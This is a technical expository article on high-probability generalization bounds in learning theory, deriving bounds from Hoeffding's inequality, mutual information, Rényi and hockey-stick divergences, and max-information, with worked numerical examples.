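# High-probability generalization bounds from max-information, differential privacy, alpha-mutual information and uniform stability

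## The generalization gap and what a high-probability guarantee promises

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a rule, called a hypothesis. If the hypothesis fits accidents of those particular examples (overfitting), its performance on them overstates how well it will do on new data, and this can't be detected from that performance alone. A generalization bound, a central subject of statistical learning theory, is a mathematical limit on how much worse the hypothesis can perform on new data than on the original examples. A high-probability bound holds except on an event of small probability, and quite different properties of the algorithm can support one.

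*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates the problem with fictitious medical records, each containing two biological markers and a label showing whether the patient has a disease. A convoluted boundary in the plane of the markers classifies every training patient correctly but fails on new ones. A simple boundary misclassifies a few training patients and does about as well on new ones, so only its training error reliably predicts its error on new patients.

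### Sample, hypothesis and gap

Let D be an unknown distribution over examples. The sample S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n independent draws from D. The algorithm A maps S to a hypothesis W, possibly with the help of its own random coins. A loss function ℓ(w, z) with values in [0, 1] scores hypothesis w on example z; in the medical case it is 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one. Two averages of the loss matter:

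- the population risk L(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], where Z is a new draw from D;
- the empirical risk L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ), the average loss on the sample.

The generalization gap is the population loss minus the training loss, gen(w, S) = L(w) − L_S(w). A positive gap means that the training loss underestimates the population loss. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sign, while *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) defines the gap as an absolute value. Below, the gap is signed, and absolute values appear where a bound covers both directions.

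We can compute L_S(W) from the sample, but not L(W), because D is unknown. A bound on the gap therefore lets us use L_S(W) to bound the expected loss on future patients, provided they come from the same distribution as the past ones.

### When the hypothesis comes before the data

Suppose first that someone picks w without looking at S. Then the gap is small by a classical result on sums of independent bounded variables. For independent X₁, …, Xₙ with Xᵢ in [aᵢ, bᵢ] and sum T, MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the two-sided form

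P(|T − E[T]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Put Xᵢ = ℓ(w, Zᵢ), so that every range has length at most 1, and t = nη. The result is

P(|gen(w, S)| > η) ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²).

The proof is short, and it is worth having in view because one of its steps is about to fail.

1. For any λ > 0, the gap exceeds η exactly when exp(λ·gen) exceeds exp(λη). Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds t with probability at most its mean divided by t) then gives P(gen > η) ≤ exp(−λη) · E[exp(λ·gen)].
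2. The gap is the average of the n terms L(w) − ℓ(w, Zᵢ). These are independent and have mean zero, so the expectation of the exponential splits into a product of n factors, one for each example.
3. Hoeffding's lemma states that a mean-zero variable X confined to an interval of length 1 satisfies E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²/8). With s = λ/n, the product is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).
4. The choice λ = 4nη minimizes the exponent −λη + λ²/(8n) and makes it −2nη². The same argument for the other tail supplies the factor 2.

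Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for η shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute gap is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 10,000, this bound is 0.014 at δ = 0.05 and 0.027 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so making failure 50,000 times rarer only about doubles the bound.

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, describe the situation as a protocol in which a learner hands over a finished w before a verifier draws S. They call the result a test-set bound. It is tight and simple, but the examples in S can't be used for training.

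### Where the proof breaks

Now let W = A(S). Step 2 fails for two reasons. The terms L(W) − ℓ(W, Zᵢ) are no longer independent, because they all contain W, which depends on the whole sample. They also need not have mean zero, because a typical algorithm selects W for its low losses ℓ(W, Zᵢ).

Suppose we have 100 examples whose labels are fair coin flips, and 1,000 predictors that guess at random, independently of one another. Every predictor has population risk 1/2. By Hoeffding's one-sided bound, a predictor chosen before seeing the data has a gap of 0.15 or more with probability at most 1.1%. If an algorithm instead returns the predictor with the lowest training error, the probability of a gap that large is about 83%.

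The extreme case is a memorizer, which returns a hypothesis that stores S and has loss 0 on the stored examples and loss 1 on everything else. If D is continuous, a new example almost surely differs from all the stored ones, so the gap is 1, the largest possible, for every sample.

One old solution is to require a small gap for all hypotheses at once. With 1,000 candidates, the failure probabilities add up to at most 1,000 times the Hoeffding bound, which adds only log 1,000 inside the square root in the bound on the gap. For infinite classes of binary classifiers, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way) takes the place of the logarithm. The resulting bounds depend on the class of hypotheses but not on how the algorithm chooses among them. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information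 Density and Conditional Information Density*, judge them crude for modern machine learning algorithms.

Another repair starts by applying Hoeffding's inequality to a fresh sample. Suppose the algorithm outputs W, and a new sample S′ is then drawn independently of W. Given W, the new sample is a test set, so |gen(W, S′)| exceeds η with probability at most 2 exp(−2nη²). The pair (S′, W) follows the product distribution, in which sample and hypothesis are independent, while the actual pair (S, W) follows the joint distribution. Esposito and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to each fixed hypothesis and then extend the result to the dependent pair, with a bound that weakens as the dependence grows.

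### McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality concerns averages. McDiarmid's extends it to any function of independent variables that no single variable can move far. Let f(Z₁, …, Zₙ) be such a function, and suppose that replacing the i-th argument, with the others held still, changes its value by at most cᵢ. Then

P(f(S) − E[f(S)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σᵢcᵢ²).

The proof tracks the conditional expectation of f as the examples are revealed one at a time. Given the earlier examples, the change in that expectation from revealing the i-th example lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies at each step and the exponents in the resulting bounds add. For the empirical risk of a fixed w, every cᵢ is 1/n, and the inequality reduces to Hoeffding's bound.

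McDiarmid's inequality is useful here because f may contain the algorithm. For a deterministic A, the gap gen(A(S), S) is a function of n independent examples, so the inequality applies even though W depends on S, as long as changing one example can't shift the gap by much. But it only bounds how far f(S) is likely to be from its mean, which may not be close to zero. The memorizer's gap doesn't change when one example changes, so it concentrates perfectly around 1. A proof that uses McDiarmid's inequality therefore needs a separate argument that the expected gap is small.

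### Three kinds of guarantee

A randomized algorithm has two sources of randomness, the sample and the algorithm's own random choices, and a guarantee may average over both, one or neither.

A bound in expectation limits |E[gen(W, S)]|, with the average taken over samples and coins together. It is the weakest form, and positive and negative gaps can cancel inside it. A PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, but what it limits is the gap averaged over the coins, E[gen(W, S) | S]. It suits a user who draws a new hypothesis from the algorithm's output distribution for every use. A single-draw bound limits the gap of the one hypothesis that came out:

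P(|gen(W, S)| > η) ≤ δ, over the sample and the coins jointly.

For a deterministic algorithm, the PAC-Bayesian and single-draw forms coincide. Hellström and colleagues consider the single-draw form arguably the most relevant in practice, since people usually train once, on one data set, and deploy the result. Its drawback is that it covers only one particular algorithm, whereas many PAC-Bayesian bounds hold simultaneously for every output distribution. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) ranks single-draw bounds as the hardest to obtain and bounds in expectation as the easiest.

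The phrase "high-probability" carries a further condition. Hellström and Durisi reserve it for bounds that depend on 1/δ at most logarithmically, as Hoeffding's does.

### What an average costs in the tail

A bound on an average gives a weak tail bound. If E|gen(W, S)| ≤ m, then Markov's inequality gives P(|gen(W, S)| ≥ η) ≤ m/η, and the right-hand side equals δ when η = m/δ. The absolute value must be inside the expectation because Markov's inequality applies only to non-negative variables.

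At δ = 0.05 the factor 1/δ is 20, against log(1/δ) ≈ 3.0, a nuisance one could live with. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the factor is a million, against 13.8. Sample sizes make the difference more vivid. For a fixed hypothesis the gap has variance at most 1/(4n), so its expected absolute value is at most 1/(2√n), and Markov's inequality can compete with Hoeffding's on the same problem. To guarantee an absolute gap below 0.1, the two need the following numbers of examples:

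| Failure probability δ | 1/δ | log(1/δ) | Examples needed via Markov | Examples needed via Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.0 | 10,000 | 185 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 25 trillion | 726 |

Here the bound is loose only because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which cannot take advantage of the light tail of the fixed hypothesis's generalization gap. For some algorithms, the gap does not have a light tail.

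### The rare leaker

Fix a hypothesis w₀ in advance and a probability p. The rare leaker ignores the sample and returns w₀ with probability 1 − p; with probability p, on the toss of its own coin, it returns the memorizer's hypothesis. The fixed hypothesis has expected gap zero and the memorizer has gap 1, so the expected gap is

(1 − p) · 0 + p · 1 = p.

Suppose p = 0.01 and n = 10,000. The expected gap of 0.01 looks excellent. A PAC-Bayesian guarantee looks nearly as good, since the gap averaged over the coins is (1 − p)·gen(w₀, S) + p, which stays below 0.037 for all but one in a million samples. But one run in a hundred outputs a hypothesis that is wrong about every new example.

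Only the single-draw guarantee reflects this, and only when δ is small enough. At δ = 0.05, the leaks are among the permitted failures, and the threshold is 0.014, almost the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for w₀ alone. Once δ falls below p, no threshold smaller than 1 is correct, and a better proof cannot change this because it is a property of the algorithm. Markov's inequality is also close to exact here, since it bounds the probability of a gap of 1 by 0.015 and the true value is 0.01. So no general argument can derive a bound logarithmic in 1/δ from a small expected gap alone.

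*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same failure can occur in a deterministic algorithm, where the sample supplies the rare event instead of an artificial coin. All examples carry the label 1, and their inputs are drawn uniformly from a very large finite domain. The construction fixes about 2ⁿ/n subsets in advance, each covering at most half of the domain. If all n training inputs fall inside one of these subsets, the algorithm returns the hypothesis that predicts 1 on that subset and 0 elsewhere; otherwise it predicts 1 everywhere. The training error is always zero, but with probability between 1/n and 4/n the true error is at least 1/2. The output reveals only a constant number of bits about the sample on average, which is why bounds based on ordinary mutual information cannot avoid a factor of 1/δ in the number of examples.

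### Four routes to a logarithmic tail

A condition that gives a single-draw bound containing log(1/δ) must therefore constrain more than averages over the algorithm's internal randomness. Four such conditions have become standard starting points.

- Max-information, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the joint distribution of S and W can exceed the product distribution on any event.
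- Differential privacy, originally a standard for protecting the people in a data set, requires that changing one example multiply the probability of any output event by at most e^ε, up to a small additive slack δ_dp.
- Alpha-mutual information replaces the largest factor by a moment, of an order set by α, of the ratio between the joint distribution and a product distribution, and it becomes a quantity called maximal leakage as α goes to infinity.
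- Uniform stability requires that replacing any one training example change the loss at any test point by at most a small number γ.

Max-information, differential privacy and alpha-mutual information all measure or limit the dependence between S and W. Uniform stability measures how much the loss changes when one training example changes. This change can be small even when W depends on S as strongly as possible. For example, a deterministic algorithm might return real-valued weights whose far decimal places encode the entire training set. If those decimals barely affect any prediction, changing one example hardly affects the loss.

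## How a measure of dependence bounds the probability of failure

The proofs that start from the dependence between S and W all use a change of measure. They combine Hoeffding's bound for an independent pair with a measure of how far the actual pair is from independence. The choice of dependence measure determines whether the final bound contains 1/δ or log(1/δ).

### One event, two probabilities

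Let B be the bad event |gen(W, S)| > η. Write P for the joint distribution of (S, W) and Q for the product of its marginals, and let p = P(B) and q = Q(B). We want to bound p. Under Q, the sample S is independent of W, so Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²).

The density ratio R = dP/dQ records how the two distributions differ. For discrete outputs, R(s, w) is the probability that the algorithm returns w on the sample s, divided by the probability that it returns w on a random sample. If S and W are independent, R equals 1 everywhere. A convex function f with f(1) = 0 turns the ratio into a single number, the f-divergence

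D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(R)],

which is zero when P and Q coincide. (This assumes that P gives probability zero to every event to which Q does; otherwise R does not exist.)

### Data processing through an indicator

Processing the pair (S, W) cannot increase the divergence between its two possible distributions, by the data processing inequality. Here the processing replaces the pair with one bit, equal to 1 if B occurs and 0 if not. The bit equals 1 with probability p under P and q under Q.

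For this case the inequality takes three lines to prove.

1. Since E_Q[R·1_B] = p, the average of R over B, with weights from Q, is p/q. Outside B the average is (1 − p)/(1 − q).
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So f(R) averages at least f(p/q) on B and at least f((1 − p)/(1 − q)) outside it.
3. Weighting the two parts by q and 1 − q gives

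D_f(P‖Q) ≥ q·f(p/q) + (1 − q)·f((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the divergence between the two coins. It remains to pick f, insert Hoeffding's bound for q and solve for p. Esposito and colleagues used this step for one of their general theorems, and Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) derive a family of inequalities from it in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*.

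### Mutual information

The function f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log R under P. The mutual information I(S; W) is this divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the product of their marginals. Xu and Raginsky (2017) used it to bound the expected gap in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. For losses in [0, 1], their bound is √(I(S; W)/(2n)).

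For a tail bound, write out the divergence between the coins:

I(S; W) ≥ p log(1/q) + (1 − p) log(1/(1 − q)) − h(p),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin with success probability p. The middle term is non-negative and h(p) is at most log 2, so

p ≤ (I(S; W) + log 2) / log(1/q) ≤ (I(S; W) + log 2) / (2nη² − log 2).

Bassily and colleagues prove this bound in four different ways, stating it in bits, so that a 1 replaces each log 2. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

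n = (I(S; W) + (1 + δ) log 2) / (2η²δ).

The number of examples required grows like I/(η²δ). Applying Markov's inequality to an expected absolute gap of order √(I/n) would require I/(η²δ²), so this is an improvement by a factor of 1/δ, but the growth is still linear in 1/δ rather than logarithmic.

Part of the looseness is easy to remove. Suppose W is independent of S, with n = 10,000 and η = 0.05. Then I = 0 and p = q, which is below 10⁻²¹, yet the bound is 0.014 because of the stray log 2. Liu and colleagues keep more of the coin inequality and obtain, for every c > 0,

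p ≤ (I(S; W) + log(1 + q(e^c − 1))) / c.

When I = 0, letting c tend to zero recovers p ≤ q. Choosing the best c is equivalent to solving the coin inequality exactly. For I = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 1,728, this lowers the bound from 0.050 to 0.034. But for any fixed positive I, the simple bound behaves like (I + log 2)/(2nη²) as n grows, and the refined bound like I/(2nη²). Both fall only in proportion to 1/n, so the refinement does not remove the factor 1/δ.

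### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

Now take f(x) = x² − 1. The result is the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_Q[R²] − 1, and the divergence between the coins simplifies to (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). Hence

p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)χ²).

Esposito and colleagues give a slightly larger but simpler bound, √(q(1 + χ²)). With either bound, p is at most of order √q, which falls exponentially in n.

The exponent 2 is only one possibility. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

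D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_Q[R^α].

It isn't an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of the one with f(x) = (x^α − 1)/(α − 1), so the indicator step applies:

p^α q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ exp((α − 1) D_α).

Dropping the second term on the left and taking the α-th root gives the version that Guan and colleagues and Esposito and colleagues both use,

p ≤ q^((α−1)/α) · exp(((α − 1)/α) D_α(P‖Q)).

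With Hoeffding's bound for q, a failure probability of δ requires

n = (D_α + log 2 + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ)) / (2η²).

At α = 2 this is the chi-squared bound in its neater form, since D₂ = log(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, the factor in front of log(1/δ) falls to 1 and D_α rises to D_∞, the logarithm of the largest value of R. The bound becomes

p ≤ q · exp(D_∞(P‖Q)),

which is Hoeffding's inequality multiplied by the largest density ratio. D_∞ between these two distributions is the max-information. In the other direction, as α falls to 1, the exponent of q goes to zero and the bound becomes the useless p ≤ 1. The mutual-information bound is therefore not a limiting case of the Rényi bounds and needs its own derivation.

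D_α never decreases as α grows, so a better dependence on δ usually comes with a larger divergence. An example in which all the divergences agree isolates the first effect. Suppose a deterministic algorithm returns each of 1,000 hypotheses with equal probability over the draw of the sample. Then R is either 0 or 1,000, and the mutual information and every D_α equal log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. To guarantee an absolute gap of at most 0.1, the bounds need these numbers of examples:

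| Measure | Bound on p | δ = 0.05 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | (I + log 2)/log(1/q) | 7,636 | 380 million |
| Rényi, α = 1.1 | q^(1/11) · exp(D_α/11) | 2,028 | 7,979 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | q^(1/2) · exp(D_α/2) | 680 | 1,762 |
| Rényi, infinite order | q · exp(D_∞) | 530 | 1,071 |
| None (hypothesis fixed in advance) | q | 185 | 726 |

Even α = 1.1, with a factor of 11 in front of log(1/δ), needs fewer than 8,000 examples where mutual information needs 380 million.

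The reference distribution need not use the true law of W. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each fixed hypothesis, so the bound on q still holds if S is paired with an independent draw from any law on outputs. Choosing the law that minimizes D_α leads to alpha-mutual information. Guan and colleagues instead fix a law before seeing the data. If that law is uniform on 1,000 hypotheses, R is at most 1,000 for every algorithm that chooses among them, and p ≤ 1,000·q, which is the union bound over the 1,000 hypotheses.

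### Why higher moments give a logarithm

To have probability p under P and only q under Q, the event B needs a density ratio that averages p/q on it. Its contribution to E_Q[R^α] is then at least

q · (p/q)^α = p^α q^(1−α),

while its contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about p log(p/q).

If q = e⁻⁵⁰ and p = 0.01, the ratio on B must average about 5 × 10¹⁹. Its contribution to the mutual information is the logarithm of this average, 45.4, times the probability 0.01, or 0.45 nats (units of information with natural logarithms). An algorithm with one nat of mutual information can therefore fail this often. But the second moment of R would have to be at least 5 × 10¹⁷, so D₂ would have to be at least 40.8. If D₂ is at most 1, p can't exceed 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

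The same contrast separated Markov's inequality from Hoeffding's. Mutual information is the mean of log R under the joint distribution, and a bound on a mean gives a weak tail. The Rényi divergence controls an exponential moment of the same variable, because

E_P[exp((α − 1) log R)] = E_Q[R^α] = exp((α − 1) D_α).

Applying Markov's inequality to this exponential gives P(R > t) ≤ exp((α − 1)(D_α − log t)). The upper tail of log R therefore decays exponentially, so R can be very large only with very small probability.

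### The hockey-stick inequality

A bounded moment limits the size and the frequency of large ratios together. The hockey-stick divergence separates the two. For t ≥ 1,

E_t(P‖Q) = max over events O of [P(O) − t·Q(O)] = E_Q[max(R − t, 0)],

with a supremum if no event attains the maximum. The name comes from the graph of max(x − t, 0), which is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line. Since B is one of the events O,

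p ≤ t·q + E_t(P‖Q).

Liu and colleagues obtain this from the indicator step with f(x) = max(x − t, 0), though it also follows directly from the definition as a maximum. The term t·q covers the part of the ratio up to t, and E_t covers the excess. If both terms are at most δ/2, the gap is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, and the first condition requires only

n ≥ log(4t/δ) / (2η²).

So the ratio can be very large, or even infinite, as long as this happens rarely enough. Liu and colleagues also show that E_t ≤ β holds exactly when the β-approximate max-information is at most log t.

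Their inequality sharpens the strong converse lemma, an older tool from information theory on which Hellström and Durisi built their bounds:

p ≤ t·q + P(R > t).

The event R > t maximizes P(O) − t·Q(O), so E_t equals P(R > t) − t·Q(R > t). The older lemma uses only the first term, which measures how often the ratio exceeds t, while the hockey-stick divergence E_t also depends on how far the ratio exceeds it. The gain from using E_t depends on the tail of R. If P(R > u) = u^(−a) for all u ≥ 1, then E_t is smaller than P(R > t) by a factor of 1 + a, which is useful but doesn't change the rate.

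The hockey-stick inequality also does not turn a bound on mutual information into a tail bound that is logarithmic in 1/δ. Liu and colleagues use the estimate E_t ≤ (I(S; W) + 2/e)/log t to bound the average gap. For this estimate to be at most δ/2, log t must be of order I(S; W)/δ, which reintroduces the factor 1/δ.

### In what sense the indicator step is optimal

Any f-divergence is also the largest value of E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] over test functions T, where f* is the convex conjugate of f. Many change-of-measure proofs use a convenient T, which makes the bound somewhat looser. Liu and colleagues restrict T to functions that take one value on B and another outside it, and show that the best such T gives exactly the divergence between the two coins. So for a given f, no other T of this kind gives a sharper relation between p, q and D_f.

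If R is constant on B and constant outside B, Jensen's inequality holds with equality, and so does the coin inequality. Someone who knows only q and D_f therefore can't rule out any p that satisfies the coin inequality. The simplified formulas can still be loose because they drop terms after the indicator step.

This optimality concerns pairs of distributions in general, with f fixed. It doesn't identify the best f, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which of their bounds suits which setting. It also leaves open whether a learning algorithm, whose sample consists of n independent draws, can produce the worst case.

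### Is the factor 1/δ unavoidable?

Two calculations show why the deterministic algorithm of Bassily and colleagues, described earlier, comes close to the worst case for mutual information. The algorithm predicts 1 everywhere unless all n training inputs fall inside one of its prearranged subsets.

Failure here means a generalization gap of at least 1/2. If we draw about 4·2ⁿ/n subsets at random, each covering half of the domain, a given subset contains all n inputs with probability about 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that at least one subset does is therefore at most about 4/n. Overlaps between the subsets reduce this probability only slightly, and if the domain is large enough, some choice of subsets keeps it between 1/n and 4/n.

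The other concerns information. For a deterministic algorithm, I(S; W) is the entropy of the output. With M subsets and failure probability p, it is at most

(1 − p) log(1/(1 − p)) + p log(M/p).

Since log M is about n log 2 and p is at most 4/n, this stays near or below 4 log 2 ≈ 2.8 nats however large n is. A failure gives roughly n bits of information about the sample, but failures have probability of order 1/n, so the average information does not grow with n.

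For η just below 1/2, the mutual-information bound on this algorithm is about 7/n, at most seven times the true failure probability. A logarithmic bound in terms of I would be badly wrong. At n = 1,000, replacing D_∞ by 2.8 nats in the infinite-order inequality would put the failure probability below 10⁻²¹⁰, although the true value is at least 0.001. Bounds that use the Rényi divergences avoid this error. For a deterministic algorithm, D₂ is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, here about 0.69n, and the resulting bound exceeds 1.

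So no bound that uses only n, η and the mutual information can avoid the factor 1/δ in general. For algorithms with zero training error, Bassily and colleagues show that the denominator improves from order nη² to order nη, but the dependence on δ stays the same because their counterexample always has zero training error. They mention confidence boosting as a remedy. This typically means training on several separate batches and using fresh data to choose among the results, which changes the algorithm instead of improving the analysis of the original one.

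### The rare leaker again

The rare leaker returns a fixed hypothesis w₀ with probability 0.99 and the memorizer's hypothesis with probability 0.01. With continuous data, the mutual information between its output and the sample is infinite, because the memorizer's hypothesis identifies the sample exactly. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that, in general, these divergences give vacuous guarantees if the reference distribution puts no density on something the algorithm may return, even very rarely.

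To obtain finite numbers, let each example take one of 10⁹ equally likely values, with n = 10,000. The memorizer then reveals all of S, which is 10,000 · log 10⁹ ≈ 207,233 nats. The leaker reveals a hundredth of that on average, so I(S; W) ≈ 2,072 nats. The mutual-information bound on the probability of a gap above 1/2 is 0.41, while the true probability is 0.01. The bound is correctly proportional to the leak probability, but it is 41 times too large because each leak reveals about 41 times as much information as a failure of this size requires (207,233 nats against roughly 2nη² = 5,000).

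The Rényi bounds are worse. The density ratio is 1 when the algorithm returns w₀ and 10^(90,000) when it leaks. D_∞ is therefore 207,233, the same as for an algorithm that always leaks. The rarity of the leaks lowers D₂ by only log 100 ≈ 4.6, so both bounds are far above 1.

The hockey-stick inequality with t = 1 gives almost exactly the right answer. The ratio exceeds 1 only when the algorithm leaks, so E₁ is at most 0.01 and

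p ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²) + 0.01.

The strong converse lemma does equally well here. When E₁ is defined as a maximum over events, it has the same limit for continuous data, where R does not exist. At δ = 0.05, the hockey-stick inequality gives the same threshold as before, 0.014. Below δ = 0.01 it gives no threshold, as it must for this algorithm.

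## Max-information and its approximate version

The hockey-stick bound p ≤ t·q + E_t leaves the choice of t open. With max-information, we first choose how much excess probability E_t to allow, then find the smallest t that keeps E_t within that limit.

### Definitions

Dwork, Feldman, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth define max-information in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with logarithms to base 2. In natural logarithms, for samples and outputs with finitely many possible values, the definition is

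I_∞(S; W) = log max over (s, w) of P(s, w)/Q(s, w),

where P is again the joint distribution and Q the product distribution. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which

P(S = s | W = w) ≤ e^k · P(S = s)

for every s and w that can occur. Seeing the output can therefore multiply the probability of any particular sample by at most e^k. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sample can multiply the probability of any particular output by at most the same factor.

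For a slack β between 0 and 1, the β-approximate max-information is

I_∞^β(S; W) = log max over events O with P(O) > β of (P(O) − β)/Q(O).

When β = 0, this reduces to the pure version. When β > 0, the maximum must be taken over events rather than single pairs (s, w), because β applies to the probability of the whole event. A single pair with probability below β cannot affect the maximum, but an event containing many such pairs can.

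### The transfer rule

Let k be the β-approximate max-information between S and W. Then every event O satisfies

P(O) ≤ e^k · Q(O) + β.

If P(O) ≤ β, the rule holds trivially. Otherwise O is one of the events in the maximum, so (P(O) − β)/Q(O) ≤ e^k, and rearranging gives the rule.

Subtracting e^k · Q(O) from both sides and taking the largest value over all events turns the rule into E_t ≤ β at t = e^k. For k ≥ 0 each step is reversible, which proves the equivalence mentioned earlier. Since E_t decreases as t grows, the approximate max-information is the logarithm of the value of t at which E_t falls to β.

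In *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) state this equivalence with a second inequality that swaps P and Q. The second inequality doesn't follow, but generalization bounds never need it. If S is a fair coin and W = S, then k = log 2 with no slack, yet the event S ≠ W has product probability 1/2 and joint probability 0, so e^k times the joint probability can't bound the product probability for any finite k.

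The rule also holds after post-processing, with no increase in k. If a new quantity is computed from W without using S again, any event about S and that quantity is also an event about S, W and possibly some independent random bits.

### What the slack excuses

For a deterministic algorithm, the density ratio at (s, A(s)) is 1/P(W = A(s)), so the pure max-information is log(1/p), where p is the probability of the rarest output. An algorithm that returns one hypothesis with probability 1 − 10⁻¹² over the samples, and a second hypothesis otherwise, has a pure max-information of ln(10¹²) ≈ 27.6 nats. If the outputs vary continuously with continuous data, the pure max-information is infinite.

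A value of k that holds for every distribution of the data may have to be even larger. Consider two samples s and s′, and a distribution that produces s with a tiny probability and s′ otherwise. The overall probability of an output w is then close to P(w | s′), so the density ratio at (s, w) is close to P(w | s)/P(w | s′). No distribution gives a ratio above the largest of these, because P(w) is an average of the probabilities P(w | s′) and can't be below the smallest of them. The worst-case pure max-information is therefore the log of the largest factor by which the probability of any output can differ between any two samples. This factor is infinite for a deterministic algorithm that can return two different outputs.

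A positive β removes the problem when the large ratios are rare. The discrete version of the rare leaker leaks with probability 0.01, so a slack of β = 0.01 accounts for all the leaks and lowers the value from 207,233 nats to essentially zero.

A slack of β = 0.005 covers only half of the bad event's probability of 0.01. The excess at level t is 0.01 · (1 − t/10^(90,000)), which falls to 0.005 only when t reaches half of 10^(90,000). The approximate max-information is then 207,232 nats, just log 2 below the pure value. Because the ratio is so extreme, even a slack only slightly too small to cover the bad event barely lowers the max-information.

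### From k to a bound on the gap

For the event |gen(W, S)| > η, the transfer rule and Hoeffding's inequality give

P(|gen(W, S)| > η) ≤ 2 exp(k − 2nη²) + β.

If each term gets half of δ, as with the hockey-stick inequality, the gap is at most

η = √((k + log(4/δ))/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the (δ/2)-approximate max-information. As a rule of thumb, half of Hoeffding's exponent survives as long as k ≤ nη², because then exp(k − 2nη²) ≤ exp(−nη²). At n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, that allows 25 nats.

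The formula depends on δ both directly, through log(4/δ), and indirectly, through k, which bounds the max-information with slack β = δ/2. Because k may grow as the slack shrinks, the overall dependence on 1/δ may not be logarithmic. A value of k is therefore of little use without its β. For example, k = 5 at β = 0.01 gives no guarantee at δ = 0.01 or below.

How much this matters depends on the tail of the density ratio. If P(R > u) = 1/u for all u ≥ 1, then E_t = 1/(2t), so k = log(1/(2β)), which is log(1/δ) at β = δ/2. The numerator under the square root becomes log(1/δ) + log(4/δ) = 2 log(2/δ). This is twice the numerator in Hoeffding's inequality for an independent hypothesis, so the dependence between S and W widens the bound by a factor of √2 at every δ. With a heavier tail, P(R > u) = u^(−1/10), the coefficient of log(1/δ) rises from 2 to 11.

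If we know only the mutual information, the dependence on 1/δ is no longer logarithmic. Rogers and colleagues prove that m bits of mutual information imply a β-approximate max-information of at most (m + 0.54)/β bits. In nats the constant 0.54 becomes 0.37, so one nat of mutual information at δ = 10⁻⁶ gives a k of about 2.7 million. The number of examples needed for a fixed threshold then grows like 1/δ, as it did when we applied the mutual-information bound directly.

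### Algorithms with few possible outputs

One general bound on k requires no knowledge of the data distribution. If an algorithm has at most M possible outputs, then for every β > 0

k ≤ log(M/β).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* calls this a description-length bound because log₂ M bits are enough to specify the output. The proof works by counting rare outputs.

1. The density ratio is P(w | s)/P(w). The numerator is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/P(w).
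2. The ratio can reach M/β only if P(w) ≤ β/M. There are at most M such outputs, so the algorithm returns one of them with probability at most M · β/M = β.
3. Hence P(R ≥ M/β) ≤ β. By the strong converse lemma, every event O satisfies P(O) ≤ (M/β) · Q(O) + β, which is the transfer rule with k = log(M/β).

The proof never asks whether the algorithm is deterministic, so the bound covers the very algorithms for which the pure version can be infinite.

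For an algorithm with 100 possible outputs, n = 10,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the slack is β = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so k ≤ log(2 × 10⁸) ≈ 19.1. The other term is log(4 × 10⁶) ≈ 15.2. The two terms sum to 34.3, so the threshold is √(34.3/20,000) ≈ 0.041.

A union bound over the 100 outputs gives 0.031, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.027 for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. Max-information gives a threshold a third larger than the union bound's, so it needs 80% more examples to reach the same threshold. If q is the product probability of the bad event, the union bound gives M·q, while the transfer rule gives (M/β)·q + β, which is smallest at β = √(Mq) and then equals 2√(Mq). The square root halves the exponent, which is why log(1/δ) appears with a factor of 2. The union bound is therefore better when only the number of outputs is known. Max-information is useful when an analysis combines procedures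 that have few outputs with procedures that are safe for some other reason, such as differential privacy, because both kinds then have a value of k.

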